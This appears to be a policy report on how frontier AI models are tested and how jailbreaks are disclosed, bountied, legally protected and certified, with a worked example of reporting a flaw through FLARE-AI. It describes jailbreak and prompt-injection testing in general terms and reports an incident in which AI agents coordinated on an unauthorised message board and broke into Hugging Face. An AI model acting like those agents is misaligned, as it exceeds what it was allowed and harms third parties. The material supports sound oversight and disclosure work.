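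The clearinghouse also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. This protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for documents about the whole programme. Congress then extended it twice, the second time only until the end of September 2026. Latham & Watkins adds that the order does not settle whether the public could obtain what a company submits, or whether the government could use it against the company. Both uncertainties give companies a reason to share less.

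The order's best-known clause says only that nothing in its testing section authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the order gives companies no rights that they can enforce in court. The Commerce Department therefore did not have to contradict the order when it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later.

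### The framework nobody outside may read

On 3 August, an official announced that the framework was complete but refused to describe it. The official acknowledged that it was not classified but said that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's complaint. The administration went through the framework with companies at the White House the next day, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who attended or were briefed.

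Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed rather than open-weight, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the government's 30-day review, which several offices would share, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense for testing jailbreaks, because a test of an early version reveals little about the finished safeguards, but late submission also leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find.

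The government has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part, and Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies absent from the meeting may have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not seen.

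Excluding open-weight models makes some sense, since officials can't do much about a model that anyone can already download. But the exclusion covers Chinese models such as the easily jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and also unreleased American open-weight models, for which an early test would still be useful. Some open-weight developers dislike the exclusion because, they told Nolan, customers might start to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

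There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, because publishing it would show attackers what the government fears and let developers train their models to do well on it. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who conducts the review, what happens when a model does badly and how a company becomes a trusted partner. Protect Democracy asked only for this unclassified material. It sued on 1 September and reached an agreement with the government later that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a test of its safeguards or how demanding that test was.

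### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic has published more than most companies about what it will let the government do. On 30 June, the day the export controls ended, it made four commitments. It will give designated agencies early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers. When someone finds a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards with them for testing. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other companies towards a common voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

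The promises about safeguards are the most useful here because they fill the gap in the order, but they are loose. Anthropic set no deadlines or amounts, and it will presumably decide for itself which models advance the frontier and which jailbreaks are significant. In the same announcement, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to every leading developer, so one of the main participants in voluntary testing does not regard voluntary testing as a substitute for law.

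### Evaluators inside the companies

Unlike secret government tests, outside evaluations produce a published report. Evaluators can write one only if a company gives them access, and in autumn 2026 two companies gave them more access than before.

In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

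OpenAI gave access to more organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, it announced agreements with four: METR again; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways of examining how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

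On paper, METR has more freedom at Anthropic. OpenAI's right to redact could prove broad, depending on how OpenAI uses it, because most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential in some sense. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that a company that has let in four evaluators would find it harder to get rid of a critical one quietly. Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator and whose visit the bank cannot end, METR is inside both companies because they invited it.

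An invited evaluator can still publish embarrassing findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the two groups used about 1,300 records of the agents' work to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and how some 700 had joined the attack. They published this on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report and about six weeks after the incident. This is impressive, and far more than the government has released about any of its tests. But it was a fairly easy case because OpenAI had already admitted the break-in. It would be harder for an evaluator to publish a serious jailbreak it found just before a launch, when only it and the company knew.

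An evaluator that needs access to next year's model has a reason to word this year's report gently and to accept a scope that leaves out awkward subjects, even if nobody threatens it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Liu's main complaint is about the government, because the NSA both helps to set the threshold for covered models and decides which models reach it, and nobody outside can catch its mistakes. But the proposal would also reduce dependence on developers. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff and do not rely on developers for money, though they would still need developers to hand over their models.

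The current arrangements also provide only limited information about jailbreaks. METR and Apollo are better known for studying what models do on their own than for breaking safeguards, which is more the speciality of AISI and FAR.AI. A company could give METR excellent access and still know little about how well its classifiers would withstand a determined attacker.

Two broader agreements call for more outside evaluation but give few details of how it would work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though the president called it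 morally binding.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be valuable if a jailbreak that works on one company's model also works on another's. But a company can decide that outside testing is not "appropriate" for its own model.

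### How voluntary is it?

Critics of the June order argue that no agreement is voluntary when the government can take a company's product away. The export-control directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The White House only made a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government impose the directive on Anthropic, a rival.

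This criticism comes from people who agree on little else. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. The Next Web argued that the framework's classified benchmarks, secret thresholds and 30-day preview together work as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

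Defenders of the order can answer that both interventions came before the framework was ready, and that a settled procedure was what was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI disliked the case-by-case decisions of June and pressed the administration to codify a process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). But a procedure only helps if companies can rely on it. Because the order does not limit the government's other powers, a company can hand over its model, cooperate for 30 days, fix everything the testers find and still face an export order the following week.

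That possibility undermines the main argument for voluntary testing, which is that companies can admit weaknesses safely. The export-control directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, that reached officials. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that it may lose the product if it tells the government. Anthropic promised to share more after June, which suggests that pressure can lead companies to disclose more as well as less. But it made that promise when it had strong reasons to please the government, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether other companies have become more guarded.

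CAISI's loss of independence makes the problem worse. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that in May staff had to take down a web page about the centre's new testing agreements, without explanation, days after it went up. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that by October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Companies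 have less reason to share information with a technical body if they suspect that political staff will read all of it, and the public has less reason to trust its findings.

The security agencies may not be able to take over all of the work. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give the NSA the main role, replacing voluntary access with a compulsory review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies would then know that they had to take part, but they might not know what the NSA was looking for, depending on how much of the review it kept secret.

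Voluntary testing has worked best where the tester had little power over the company and could publish what it found, as AISI has done in Britain. The American scheme currently meets neither condition. The administration could restore much of the openness by publishing the framework's procedures and letting CAISI release its reports again, and neither step would need a new law or expose the classified benchmark. Reducing the government's power over companies is harder, because no president is likely to give up the power to act against a model that seems dangerous. But a published rule on how serious a jailbreak must be before the government uses that power would give companies some protection when they report one.

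## The case for coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks

No test before release finds every jailbreak, and many of the people who find the rest work for neither a developer nor a government. Coordinated disclosure lets them report a jailbreak privately, before criminals discover it, and publish their findings later. Software companies have used this process for decades, but few AI companies use it for jailbreaks.

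### How it works for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher examining an accounting program finds a flaw that lets strangers read customers' invoices. She sends the maker a report that explains how to reproduce it. The maker's staff triage the report, which means they check whether the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and decide how quickly to act. While they work on a fix, both sides keep the details secret under an embargo. Once the fix is out, the maker publishes an advisory, a notice to customers that lists the affected versions and what to install.

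An embargo's end date matters as much as its secrecy, because a company that knows the researcher will publish in a few weeks has a reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. Embargoes are often short. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, for example, it aims to share the details with defenders after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others.

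A flaw in a widely used component may affect hundreds of products, and one researcher can't contact all their makers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosure since 1988. Its staff receive reports, tell the affected companies, arrange the embargo and publish the advisory. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score on a common scale. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, no single company owns the flaw or can suppress it indefinitely. Researchers established that principle only after a long struggle with software companies.

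### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

Developers usually respond to a reported jailbreak by blocking that technique, which leaves its variations to be found later. A jailbreak advisory therefore can't offer a fix as definite as the new version that an advisory for an accounting program tells customers to install. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two further problems. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one bad answer proves little and a good report has to show how often the attack works. Developers also change hosted models without giving users a version number, and after a change outsiders can't reproduce the flaw or confirm that it existed.

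Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google's staff fail to reproduce a reported flaw, they can't tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred attempts.

Jailbreaks also fit poorly with the official definition of a vulnerability. The CVE programme counts only weaknesses that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The invoice flaw qualifies, but a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent does not, because it endangers other people without impairing the chatbot. Cattell and colleagues therefore prefer the word "flaw", which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Because developers and researchers will disagree about what counts as a flaw, Cattell and colleagues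 propose that an independent panel decide. The organisers of a public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference tried such a panel in 2024.

A jailbreak can transfer between models that share no code. A company can check whether its software contains a known faulty component, but someone has to try a jailbreak on each model to find out whether it works there. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to only one developer may unknowingly leave several others exposed.

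Rating severity causes the most friction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. Developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and they have an incentive to grade low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. Anthropic and its partners have published a draft of a common scale for cyber jailbreaks.

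### What developers accept today

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws. Most AI companies have one, but most of these programmes cover break-ins and data leaks and exclude jailbreaks.

| Channel | Who can report | Jailbreaks accepted | Highest reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
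| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Anyone | None, with case-by-case exceptions | Varies | Not specific to jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No jailbreak programme | None | None | No agreed procedure |

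When OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks but said that it might reward flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. It keeps biological jailbreaks in a private programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made that programme permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Under the earlier version, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, an entrant could win the full prize only by finding one prompt that made the model answer all five test questions without triggering moderation. The non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

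Entrants to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* get free access to a model with the company's current classifiers, which saves them a lot of money and lets them attack the real defences. In return, they may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. It sets rewards at its discretion, using an internal rubric.

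Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Its main drawback is that it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to pressure on Anthropic after the June export controls, rather than to a difference in danger. The timing supports their explanation, but biology does justify some extra secrecy, because instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous for years, while engineers can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals. That is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it hardly justifies hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it.

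Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or similar weapons directly to a developer. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Anthropic also accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email. A researcher can therefore at least contact the company, though a reporting channel is less useful without legal protection and a right to publish later.

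Elsewhere their complaint seems fair. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for such problems. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but it received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they had nowhere to explain the technique behind it and got no acknowledgement.

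### Proposals for a better system

The most detailed early plan is *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Under the plan, researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates and gives figures for how often it occurs. Developers would promise legal protection to researchers who follow published rules, and would replace the usual email address with a reporting system where even anonymous researchers could follow their reports and answer questions about them. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including companies that host models or supply data.

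Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing a year later, concentrate on what developers could change immediately:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and it would appear in published statistics.
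- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover every serious kind of misuse, instead of opening for a month or two for one product.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks, and on defences that work, with each other.

The appeal is the cleverest of these ideas. It leaves the final decision with the company but makes a habit of under-grading visible.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already share some information under an agreement the Forum arranged. Outsiders don't know how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish usage figures. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. The members may share more in private, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company can't assume that the others will hear of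 it. The agreement doesn't help developers outside the Forum.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who was reporting, grade the jailbreak by a shared standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Only the companies now know how quickly they respond, so these statistics would be valuable even to people who never read technical reports.

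Telling governments and developers at the same time may be the hardest part to agree on. A report to officials led to the export controls of June 2026, so developers will be wary of a clearinghouse that could start the same process before they have had time to work on a fix. Governments won't want to learn about a serious jailbreak weeks late. A workable embargo would therefore need to bind officials as well as researchers, with an exception for emergencies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss what governments would have to promise.

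Evaluators can also adopt disclosure rules on their own. Transluce's August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards against cyber or biological misuse. It tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort.

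Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to users in mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Keeping these flaws secret often helps nobody, since criminals gain little from knowing that a chatbot flatters people, while customers can use the information to choose a safer product. The distinction between these flaws and those that qualify for an embargo is sensible, and other evaluators could copy it. However, a flaw must have a specific fix to qualify, and developers can often block one version of a universal jailbreak without removing the underlying weakness. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude some of the jailbreaks that most need an embargo.

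Transluce has also given developers a reason to treat researchers well, because it may refuse to give advance notice to a company that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

### One report's path through FLARE-AI

In July 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free website for reporting flaws in any AI system. They had begun by comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Developers said they needed to know the exact model, the version and how the user had reached it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations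 could take a day or more.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. Some security researchers tested early versions of the reporting form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the final version has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and hides those that don't apply.

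Suppose Mara, a graduate student, discovers a universal jailbreak that gets a chatbot from one company, Alder, to help with cyberattacks. It also works on a chatbot from another company, Birch. On the FLARE-AI site, she first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no, yes and no, which makes this a vulnerability report. If she had answered yes to the last question, the site would have referred her to the proper authorities and refused the material, because even possessing it can be a crime.

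Mara then identifies both chatbots and their versions. She could remain anonymous but leaves an email address in case the engineers have questions. She selects the kinds of harm that could follow and rates their severity separately for individuals and for society. She describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and adds that it worked in 34 of 40 attempts on Alder's chatbot and 21 of 40 on Birch's. She attaches her evidence and states when she hopes to publish.

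In the last of the eight steps, she downloads the report in a format that other organisations' software can process. Based on her answers, the site suggests sending it to Alder, Birch, CERT/CC and a public database of AI flaws. She removes the database because the jailbreak still works. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of her report, which makes the site a less attractive target for thieves.

CERT/CC receives the report in VINCE, the platform it uses for ordinary software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the process. Specialists review the report and, if they think it justified, arrange disclosure with Alder, Birch and any companies that have built products on the same models. They can also issue a CVE number and publish a note to alert everyone affected.

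In practice, Mara might have had a harder time in 2026. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so she might have had to send the file to Alder and Birch herself. CERT/CC's staff would also have had to decide, with few precedents, whether a jailbreak belongs in the CVE catalogue. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues knew of only two entries that concerned machine-learning systems. Neither Alder nor Birch would have been obliged to reply. FLARE-AI makes reporting much less tedious, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

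### Legal protection for researchers

People who look for jailbreaks usually break the developer's usage policy, because they have to ask for things it forbids. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. Longpre and Appel add that some terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover ordinary safety research. Their safe harbour would commit a company to take no legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules.

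Anthropic makes a similar promise in its public security bounty, but the company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether someone who reports one by email gets the same protection. Even a generous promise would bind only the company that made it, and a prosecutor could still bring a case, so complete protection would require legislation.

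Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on frontier AI from seven states. Four of the bills have become law. They create no new offence for researchers, but none of the ten contains a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for hackers who act in good faith, focused mainly on people who use AI to test other systems with the owner's permission. It expects the bills to affect them indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and concedes that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

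Connecticut's law has the best wording of the ten. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner allowed, which excludes authorised tests. This would help a consultant whom a bank hires to attack its network. It would probably do little for Mara, because Alder never gave her permission to attack its chatbot.

### Liability and the temptation not to know

Companies also have legal worries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. If a company sends an email in March acknowledging a report of a jailbreak that helps with chemical weapons, and a terrorist uses the same jailbreak in June, that email would be important evidence in a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this could explain some of the silence researchers meet when they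 report jailbreaks. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash.

Companies may plausibly ignore reports of jailbreaks so that they can later deny knowing about them, but the evidence for this is thin. A small safety team might fail to reply simply because it has too many reports to handle, and a company that ignored a clear warning might look worse in court than one that had answered it. An independent clearinghouse would reduce any temptation to ignore reports, because it would record the date on which it told a company about a jailbreak, and the company could no longer plausibly say that it didn't know.

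### Whether Europe's Cyber Resilience Act covers jailbreaks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will soon require makers of software and connected devices to adopt coordinated disclosure, as Longpre and colleagues note. From 11 September 2026, the Act also requires them to report some vulnerabilities to the authorities. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product.

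Most jailbreaks probably don't qualify as "actively exploited", which requires reliable evidence of a malicious person using the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. If a researcher like Mara finds a jailbreak and reports it privately, no malicious person is involved, so the duty doesn't arise.

A jailbreak that criminals are already using is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a jailbreak. But the Act applies to "products with digital elements", such as devices, apps and the remote computing they depend on, so it may not cover a chatbot that people use on a website. It is also unclear whether a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot from his own account has exploited anyone's system without permission. The reporting duty would more clearly apply to an attack that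 turned an AI assistant inside a product against the product's owner. Until regulators or courts settle these questions, researchers can't count on the Act to make a developer report an ordinary jailbreak.

### Does disclosure arm attackers?

Opponents of disclosure worry that publishing a jailbreak gives criminals instructions. The embargo addresses the simplest version of this worry, because the developer blocks the technique before anyone publishes it. Secrecy also protects the public less than it might seem to. In the two leading models that FAR.AI broke, its testers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks by combining simple techniques that were already public. Nor do terrorist groups need to wait for an academic paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

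Overly strict secrecy can increase the danger. Someone who refuses to sign a permanent non-disclosure agreement may post the jailbreak on social media instead, as many people do. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that reasoning, Anthropic should consider paying for reports to its own cyber channel, which is unpaid.

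The objection is stronger when a jailbreak works on more than one model. If Alder fixes a jailbreak and Mara publishes it the next day, criminals will try it on Birch's chatbot. A coordinator therefore has to contact every developer who might be affected and make the embargo long enough for the slowest reasonable fix. This gives a slow company some power to delay publication, so the embargo also needs a final date.

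The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because no fix will reach every downloaded copy, so an ordinary embargo has no natural end. Transluce's solution is to withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when developers can't feasibly patch the system. It can still report that a model is easy to jailbreak, and for what purposes. A hospital choosing a model, or a government deciding what to protect, needs that information but not the prompts.

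Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may add less danger than it appears to, because anyone with moderate skill can already retrain the model to stop refusing. But it would help people without that skill, and the technique might also work on closed models whose developers don't know about it. A researcher who finds such a jailbreak should therefore also tell the developers of closed models, who can still fix their models.

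### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google accepts that jailbreaks do real harm but doubts that a bounty is the way to address them. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons in 2024. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. Google later launched a dedicated AI bounty, with rewards of up to $20,000, but excluded jailbreaks. It said that a reward programme was not "the right format" for content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

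The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable for a rude poem but not for a weapon, which would harm people who never opened the chatbot. Duplicate reports are a real problem, and security researchers also told Longpre and colleagues that small changes of wording could produce a flood of near-identical reports. Duplicates make it harder to decide whom to pay, but a company can accept reports without paying for them. OpenAI and Anthropic also avoid most duplicates by rewarding only universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of questions.

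Google is right that nobody can fix every jailbreak, and a bounty that implied otherwise would mislead the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. A report may therefore help developers block more than the single technique it describes, even if the next researcher finds a different class.

Google's disclosure rules for the flaws it does accept are less restrictive than those of the two biology bounties. "We buy bugs, not silence," Brown and Jaycox wrote, and Google asks researchers only for reasonable notice before they publish. Jaycox later helped write the FLARE-AI paper. If Google accepted reports of universal jailbreaks on the same terms but paid no reward, it would avoid the arguments over duplicates and still learn about the most dangerous jailbreaks.

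## The case for independent audit and certification

A hospital choosing an AI assistant cannot spend thousands of hours trying to jailbreak it, and neither can its insurer. Researchers' reports help only a little, because a buyer can't easily tell whether a jailbreak that worked on one version of a model also affects the product being sold. Certification would let a qualified outsider do the testing once and give buyers, insurers and regulators a judgment they could all rely on.

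Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for independent auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details of their safeguards confidential and only experts could interpret them. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by examining a company's private records and publishing their conclusions. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in the idea.

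A certificate can also lapse, and an assessor can withdraw it. If Fable 5 had held one in June 2026, an assessor could have suspended the certificate while investigating the reported jailbreak. The suspension would have warned hospitals and banks, and everyone else could have kept using the model.

### What a certificate covers

Certification starts with a standard, a published list of requirements. An accreditation body checks that an assessor is competent to apply the standard. The assessor and the customer then agree on a scope, meaning which product, process or office the assessor will examine. If the customer passes, the assessor returns at intervals for surveillance, and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the customer no longer meets the standard.

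A certificate's scope determines what a buyer can conclude from it. Suppose a company called Cedar sells clinics a booking assistant that runs on a model made by another company, Alder. An assessor could certify Cedar's management process by checking that someone at Cedar is responsible for AI risks and that staff test products and fix the problems they find. Cedar could pass all these checks and the assistant could still be easy to jailbreak. The assessor could instead certify one version of Alder's model, but that would be weak evidence about Cedar's assistant if Cedar has relaxed a filter or connected the model to patient records. A certificate for the assistant itself, as clinics use it, would be the most useful to a clinic but would go out of date the fastest.

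*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would limit every finding to a stated version, set of components, permitted use and operating environment, so a company could not apply the finding to a brand or a whole family of models. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate audit can still mislead. A developer may submit its best-defended product while a preview version for business partners has weaker safeguards. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but help with them when another program splits the work into steps. The developer may also replace a safety classifier after the audit.

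### The main schemes

| Scheme | What it covers on jailbreaks | Who assesses | How long a result holds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI risks, with no set jailbreak test | Accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance | In use |
| prEN 18282 (EU) | Defences against manipulated inputs and other attacks | Usually the company itself | Until the system changes substantially | Draft |
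| AIUC-1 | Thousands of adversarial prompts | Approved auditor, with technical tests by AIUC | Requirements change every quarter | In use |
| AI Assurance Levels | Attacks with safeguards on and off | Independent auditors | Until a material change | Proposal, with early pilots |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Auditor hired by the developer | One year | Law, with audits from 2028 |
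| California SB 813 | Not yet settled | Auditor designated by the state | Not yet settled | Law, voluntary |

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, is the best established of these, but certification covers only a company's management process. The company has to identify its AI risks, decide who is responsible for them, keep records and correct problems. If it lists jailbreaks among those risks, the assessor can check that it tests for them as planned. The assessment would expose a company where nobody reads researchers' emails, but it would not show a buyer how hard the company's model is to break.

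The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that links certification to insurance, designed the AIUC-1 standard to add technical tests for AI agents. According to Sensiba, a firm that audits against the standard, the auditor reviews an agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop the standard, says it covers safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). Established certifiers now offer certification too, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* combines adversarial tests with a structured audit.

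For a business buying an agent today, AIUC-1 is much more informative about jailbreaks than ISO/IEC 42001. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of the test's difficulty. If most of them repeat known attacks, an agent could resist them all and still be jailbroken by a skilled person who spends an afternoon inventing a new one. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products to submit.

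### Europe's unfinished standards

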